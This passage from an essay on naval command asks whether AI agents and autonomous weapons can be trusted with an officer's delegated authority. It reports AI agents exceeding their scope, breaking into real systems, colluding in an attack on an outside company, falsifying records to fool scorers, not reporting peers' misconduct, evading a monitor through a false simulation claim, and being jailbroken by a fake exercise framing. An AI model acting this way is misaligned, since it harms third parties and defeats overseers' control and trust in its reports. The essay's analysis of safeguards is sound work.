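The two can conflict. CSIS also imagines a headquarters that learns of an attack on an important aircraft hundreds of miles away and diverts the F-35s' uncrewed aircraft to defend it, leaving the fighters to continue their mission at greater risk. A veto can't settle this conflict, for the same reason it couldn't settle the earlier dispute over the northern destroyer. Somebody must have the right to move the uncrewed aircraft, and the F-35 pilot must know they might be taken away.

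In these examples, humans mostly set limits beforehand. Planners write mission profiles that include the rules of engagement, and the pilot or headquarters then gives a direct order by choosing one. The paper leaves open whether the pilot would also approve or veto each shot, which matters a good deal when the pilot is under fire.

CSIS bases its conclusions on fictional campaigns and calls for testing them in wargames and realistic flying exercises. The flight tests it cites had a different purpose. In 2017, for example, Lockheed Martin paired an uncrewed F-16 with a ground station to test autonomous flight during simulated strikes. Such tests can show that software can fly the aircraft, but comparing control from a cockpit with control from a command centre would require flying the same mission both ways.

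## Do the conditions for delegating to officers hold for machines?

Many proposals to give machines authority over weapons rely on an analogy with officers. Navies already let officers use lethal force subject to a superior's veto, so, the argument goes, an admiral should be able to delegate to a machine on the same terms if it can do an officer's job. Heins (2018), an Air Force major writing at the Naval War College, recommends in *Letting Go of the Loop* that American commanders adapt mission command to autonomous weapons, starting with defensive ones, and accept that they will be unable to intervene during parts of a mission. Heins argues that commanders would still exercise control, though in a different way, and that an enemy who automates killing would leave the United States no choice. Michael (2020), in *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*,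 finds the US Army's seven principles of mission command well suited to these weapons and treats trust as central.

Heins's point about the enemy explains why a navy might want to delegate to a machine, but it doesn't show that the machine can handle the authority. People's trust in the machine doesn't show this either. In a survey that Michael cites, American troops who direct air strikes from the ground thought drones were riskier and less trustworthy than crewed aircraft, but those with more experience of drones were more willing to use them. Experience can raise trust in a machine even if the machine hasn't become more reliable, and the Patriot crews of 2003 trusted their software too much.

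Delegating to an officer works when the officer is competent, understands the purpose, reports honestly and in time, asks when unsure, stays within the authority given and answers for the result. It also helps that different officers rarely make the same mistake at the same time. The analogy between officers and machines holds only to the extent that machines can meet these conditions or a navy can find substitutes for them.

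### AI agents and bounded weapons

Some of the most detailed evidence concerns AI agents, which are programs built on language models that choose their own steps towards a goal and use software tools to carry them out. In July 2026 the AI company OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through a test of hacking skill and meant to keep them isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems.

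In October Anthropic, another AI company, disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic considered the real-world effects minimal. Anthropic described most of the behaviour as persistence, meaning that the model worked around a restriction when it could not finish the task as given.

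None of these agents controlled a weapon, but they are relevant to command. Their developers gave them a task and some limits, then let them choose the means without approving each step, much as an admiral does with a warfare commander.

Unlike a general-purpose agent, a Phalanx gun can't look for another way to reach its target if something blocks its fire. It fails by applying its rules to the wrong object, as the *Jarrett*'s gun did in 1991. A general-purpose agent can also fail by finding a route that nobody thought to close. The OpenAI test was also unusual because the task was hacking and many of the problems had no permitted solution. A navy therefore can't use the rates of misbehaviour to estimate how often an armed vessel would exceed its orders, though they do suggest what to test for.

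### Competence

A navy secures competence through years of service, qualifications and exercises, though it sometimes skimps, as it did with the *Gettysburg*.

Machines have a real advantage here, because a navy can test them far more often than it can test an officer. If a machine makes no mistake in n independent trials, a common rule of thumb puts the upper limit on its error rate, with 95 percent confidence, at:

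highest likely error rate ≈ 3 / n

30,000 faultless trials would show that the machine errs less than about once in 10,000 decisions. No officer could sit through that many exercises, but a machine can complete them in a simulator without tiring.

The rule holds only for situations like those in the trials. In September 2026 Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during hacking exercises. Its testing before release had not revealed misbehaviour this serious. Anthropic had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted scope. Once it knew to test for the failure, it could measure it fairly well. In repeated runs of a new exercise of this kind, the model from the worst incident took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did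 so about 30 percent of the time.

Anthropic is also cautious about the figures for the newer models, because those models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was a simulation. A navy would have the opposite worry, that if a machine can distinguish an exercise from a war, its clean record in exercises may not carry over to war. The record also applies only to the software version tested, so a major update is more like replacing an officer than retraining one.

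### Understanding what the commander wants

Officers learn an admiral's intent from conversation, shared training and long service in the same navy, so they can fill gaps in their orders. This is why Nelson could leave so much to Collingwood. A machine can draw only on its instructions and what it learned in training.

On 18 July 2026 a small Claude model, working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, the model's instructions barred it from creating accounts or submitting anything destructive, but did not explicitly bar it from submitting forms. A clerk with the same instructions would presumably have known not to send the tip.

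A fuller order would have closed that gap, but it might not have been enough. In another test, the same model had instructions to stop before the final submission, but it submitted the form several times because it expected one more confirmation page. The order covered the point, but the model misjudged where it was in the process, a kind of mistake that better drafting can't fix.

Intent is much easier to convey to a weapon with a narrow task than to a machine with a broader one, because a captain can write a rule that covers nearly the whole purpose of close missile defence. A machine that ran the antisubmarine fight would have to account for when the admiral would rather lose contact with a submarine than leave the carrier's northern side open, and no one writes down all such preferences.

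### Honest and timely reports

Under American military law, an officer who knowingly makes a false official statement commits a crime, and other ships can often tell whether a report is true. For a machine, the nearest equivalent is a recorder it can't alter, with the recorded data checked against other units' sensors.

The evidence on AI agents is mixed. In its four incidents, Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to hide what it had done. But Wijk and colleagues found that agents successfully falsified parts of the record of their own actions in about 7 percent of the transcripts they examined. These falsifications were small trials of the technique. The agents' written reasoning was about fooling an automated scoring program and rarely about deceiving people. That is only slightly reassuring for an admiral, who would see most of a machine's work through other software. Anthropic has also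 published case studies of agents altering records and hiding a code change.

A machine can also give a misleading account without falsifying anything. In the worst of Anthropic's four incidents, the model kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers edited the record to make the truth plainer and reran the model, it mostly carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. One of Anthropic's monitoring programs, when given the model's reasoning, treated the simulation claim as true and missed the incident. The *Vincennes*'s headquarters was in a similar position in 1988.

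Reports must also arrive in time. Anthropic discovered the false police tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and the police called the delay "unacceptable". The people supervising the model were at fault, since the record existed and nobody had read it. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the Trump administration now requires AI companies to notify those affected by such incidents. At sea, a log read two months later could help an inquiry, but it would be too late for a commander to veto the action.

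OpenAI's agents worked out something close to command by negation among themselves, marking messages with words such as "hold" and "veto". When one agent disappeared and left a job undone, another announced a countdown, heard no objection and did the job. The missing agent later thanked it. A different agent announced a riskier step, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and went ahead when no one answered, much like a captain who sends a last-minute UNODIR report. Another asked whether it should email an outsider, received a veto and obeyed it. These models can therefore follow the procedure, and abuse it, without being taught naval doctrine. But every veto came from another agent, and no human superior was involved.

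### Asking when unsure

A captain's standing orders specify when the officer of the watch must call the captain. Officers sometimes fail to call, as aboard the *Fitzgerald*, but they know whom to call and how. A machine needs a rule for when to ask, a working channel to a person, and some way to detect its own uncertainty.

Wijk and colleagues searched all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts of OpenAI's agents and found between three and six cases in which an agent considered telling a human about the other agents' misconduct. None of these agents told one. Some agents reasoned that reporting was not their task or that they had no means of doing it. Others took their concerns to the message board, which they treated as the authority.

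The test's creators estimate that between 30 and 40 percent of its problems were impossible to solve in the intended way. An officer given an impossible order should report that. It would probably help to let a machine do the same and to count "cannot comply" as a proper result, not a failure. This is an inference from how the agents went wrong, and Wijk and colleagues did not test it.

Designers can program a weapon to request human help whenever its confidence falls below a set level. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) illustrates the weakness of this with a ground robot that reports 95 percent confidence that it sees an enemy truck. The figure measures how well the image fits what the software learned in training. If the enemy has put up cardboard cut-outs to fool the sensor, the robot may be wrong at 95 percent confidence, and it won't request help. Officers can be confidently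 wrong too, but a second officer looking at the same cut-out may notice something odd.

### Staying within authority

An officer who knows the limits of a delegation usually keeps to them, out of habit, professional pride and fear of the consequences. OpenAI's agents often recognised in their written reasoning that the attack on Hugging Face was outside their task. Over 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the message board at the attack's height joined in anyway. One reasoned that its task was impossible and that its peers were already taking part. Wijk and colleagues found one agent that refused to take part at all and a few that held back from particular steps.

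Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that, in a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, one Claude model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs. Evidently, an instruction alone only weakly limits a capable agent that is strongly pushed towards its goal.

Navies use equipment as well as instructions to limit what their weapons do. Many naval guns have a cut-out that stops them firing when they point at their own ship, whatever the gunner does. Burak Oktenli proposes a similar safeguard for AI in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He describes an "authority gap" between what a commander has authorised and what a machine does in the seconds before anyone can intervene. If the machine finishes an action before a human can review it, the commander is responsible for a decision they never made.

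Oktenli gives two further reasons for the gap. Steps that each look harmless can add up to harm, which a check on single steps misses. An uncrewed vessel might have permission to close on a foreign warship, to switch on its fire control radar and to turn across the warship's bow, and do all three within a minute. An enemy may also persuade a model to abandon its restraint. In an intrusion disclosed in November 2025, attackers got an AI model to do most of the work of attacking about thirty organisations by telling it that it was taking part in an authorised defensive exercise. False orders can deceive officers too, which is why navies authenticate messages.

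He would put the permission to act in a separate mechanism, preferably in hardware, that the model can't influence. Before a high-stakes action the machine would pause for a set time and abort unless permission arrived. It would have more freedom for reversible actions, such as moving or collecting data, than for a strike near civilians. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an existing civilian program that does part of this. It monitors for a model trying to escape its test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

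Oktenli's pause is command by consent, since the machine does not act if the human does not answer. That suits a loitering drone or a strike on a port, but not a ship with 84 seconds before a missile arrives. His scale sets the machine's freedom by what it might hit, but it would also have to account for what the force loses by waiting. A separate lock also cannot tell whether a contact is an airliner unless it has better information than the weapon. Oktenli reports no tests of such a mechanism on a weapon, though the failures of 2026 support putting the limit outside the model.

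### Who answers for the machine

After a disaster, a navy investigates the officers involved and may end their careers. That prospect makes officers careful, and the navy learns from the inquiry what to change. A machine has no career to lose, so the threat can deter only the developer, the official who approved the weapon and the captain who switched it on.

The inquiry itself may work better for machines, because investigators can rerun a model's decisions, whereas no board could rerun the last five minutes before Captain Rogers fired on the airliner. Anthropic's researchers restarted their models from chosen points in the record, changed the evidence and watched what happened. In one incident, a model had stopped its attack when it realised that the target was real, which looked like good judgement. When the researchers reran that moment, the model usually continued the attack.

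But someone must have the access and time to do this. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to trace such misbehaviour to its causes in training. Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises and had to rely on AI to read most of the material. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. Anthropic searched its own training data for the source of its model's biased reasoning and found no single cause.

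Devitt proposes settling the problem of responsibility before the machine leaves. A commander would write an "advance control directive" authorising what the machine may do while nobody can supervise it. The model is the advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they want in case they later can't decide. Devitt holds that people are responsible for a decision only if they made it freely, knew the circumstances and were capable of acting on their judgement. An operator with a few seconds to veto a machine may meet none of these conditions and still be blamed.

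To meet these conditions, the commander would work through scenarios in simulation with lawyers, engineers and operational experts. They would slow down a fast system, such as an automatic defence against cyberattack, until people could follow each decision, and speed up a slow one, such as an underwater drone on a long patrol. The signed directive would describe the machine, its operating conditions, its permitted missions, and the commander's aims and tolerance for risk. It would also separate the manufacturer's responsibilities from the commander's and require records for a later review.

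Devitt acknowledges a lot of evidence that advance care directives, the medical precedent, do little to change the outcomes that matter, because illness rarely follows the course the patient imagined. War is no more predictable. Devitt replies that, unlike a patient, a machine can be restricted to a set of functions and can't revise the agreement. The restriction helps, but being unable to revise the agreement seems more like a drawback when the situation has changed. The comparison also tends to hide the moral difference between a patient, who consents to risks to their own body, and a commander, who accepts risks on behalf of strangers who haven't consented.

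A warfare commander would recognize much of a directive's content from operation orders and pre-planned responses. Devitt adds a named person who signs it and a record of what that person knew. This could make Michael's claim that the commander remains the final decision-maker true in practice, because the commander would make the decision when signing, but only if the commander can refuse to sign. A captain who receives an armed vessel a week before sailing, with a directive someone else drafted and software nobody aboard understands, has little more control than the operator with six seconds.

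### When every copy makes the same mistake

Suppose two fleets each have ten ships, and every ship must classify a contact at the same moment, with a 1 percent chance of being wrong. In one fleet officers make the decisions, and their errors are independent. In the other, copies of one program make them, and all ten are right or wrong together. Each fleet's admiral has time to recognise and stop one wrong shot on each occasion, but not a second.

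| Over 1,000 occasions | Ten officers | Ten copies |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions in total | 100 | 100 |
| Occasions with at least one wrong decision | about 96 | 10 |
| Occasions with all ten wrong | practically none | 10 |
| Wrong shots left after the admiral's veto | about 4 | 90 |

The officers and the program are equally accurate, and the program makes mistakes on fewer days. But the officers' mistakes nearly always come one at a time, at a rate the admiral can handle, while the program's come ten at a time. The same veto therefore stops about 96 percent of the officers' mistakes and 10 percent of the program's.

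Using identical copies also makes second opinions less useful. If two officers each err once in 100 decisions, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same decision only once in 10,000. Two copies of one machine make the same errors, so both are wrong once in 100 decisions, the same rate as with no check. An enemy who finds a decoy that fools one copy can use it to fool them all.

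Neither fleet is realistic. Officers share training, doctrine and radar pictures, so they can make the same mistakes. Three others aboard the *Vincennes* believed the false report that the airliner was descending. Copies of an AI model don't always behave alike either, since the British test went wrong in only some of its 43 runs. But their errors cluster. In one of Anthropic's incidents, four separate runs of the same exercise attacked the same real company. The agents in OpenAI's test were in contact with one another, so their shared errors probably came partly from imitation as well as from what they had in common.

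Using programs from different developers would reduce the problem, unless they had all learned from similar data. A navy might also reduce it by having a fresh copy of the same program check an identification. When Anthropic showed separate copies of its model single pieces of the evidence, without the history that led up to them, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system, so the bias had evidently built up during the task. A decoy that exploits a flaw in the model itself would still fool a fresh copy.

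One clear advantage of running the same software on every ship is that when a navy finds a fault in one copy, it can correct them all, while it has to retrain officers one by one.

### Coordinator before warfare commander

A navy could begin by giving a general-purpose machine the powers of a coordinator, who carries out tasking but may not start an action. A machine that managed the group's helicopters would match aircraft, crews and fuel to the commodore's orders. Its mistakes would mostly cause helicopters to arrive late or not at all, which the commodore would notice and could usually correct.

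The post would also make several of the conditions easy to test. The machine would sometimes have an armed helicopter idle and no order to launch it while a submarine closed on the carrier. The navy could simulate this situation thousands of times and record how often the machine tried to launch anyway, whether it asked the commodore for an order, and whether it reported the episode accurately. Aboard ship, the machine should have no electronic means of ordering a launch, because the agents of 2026 treated many restrictions as obstacles.

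Some coordinators' jobs would be risky to give to a machine even without any authority to fire. The officer who manages the common picture of radar tracks doesn't initiate action, but a wrong label on a track can lead a human to shoot down an airliner. A machine in that job could cause another disaster like that of the *Vincennes*. Coordinating helicopters is a better first job to delegate to a machine.

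Phalanx fires by itself and has never coordinated anything, but its job is so narrow that the analogy with an officer was never really needed. The analogy matters for machines that would do the broader work of a warfare commander, and the evidence is worst for those machines.

Good service as a coordinator would not by itself qualify a machine for that work. By the rule of thumb above, 3,000 helicopter assignments without an unauthorised action would suggest that the machine takes such actions in fewer than one in 1,000 assignments, but would not show whether it can tell a submarine from a whale. A navy could instead hand over a warfare commander's powers one at a time, starting with reversible actions such as moving a scout or launching an unarmed aircraft, and keep the release of weapons behind a lock that only a person can open.
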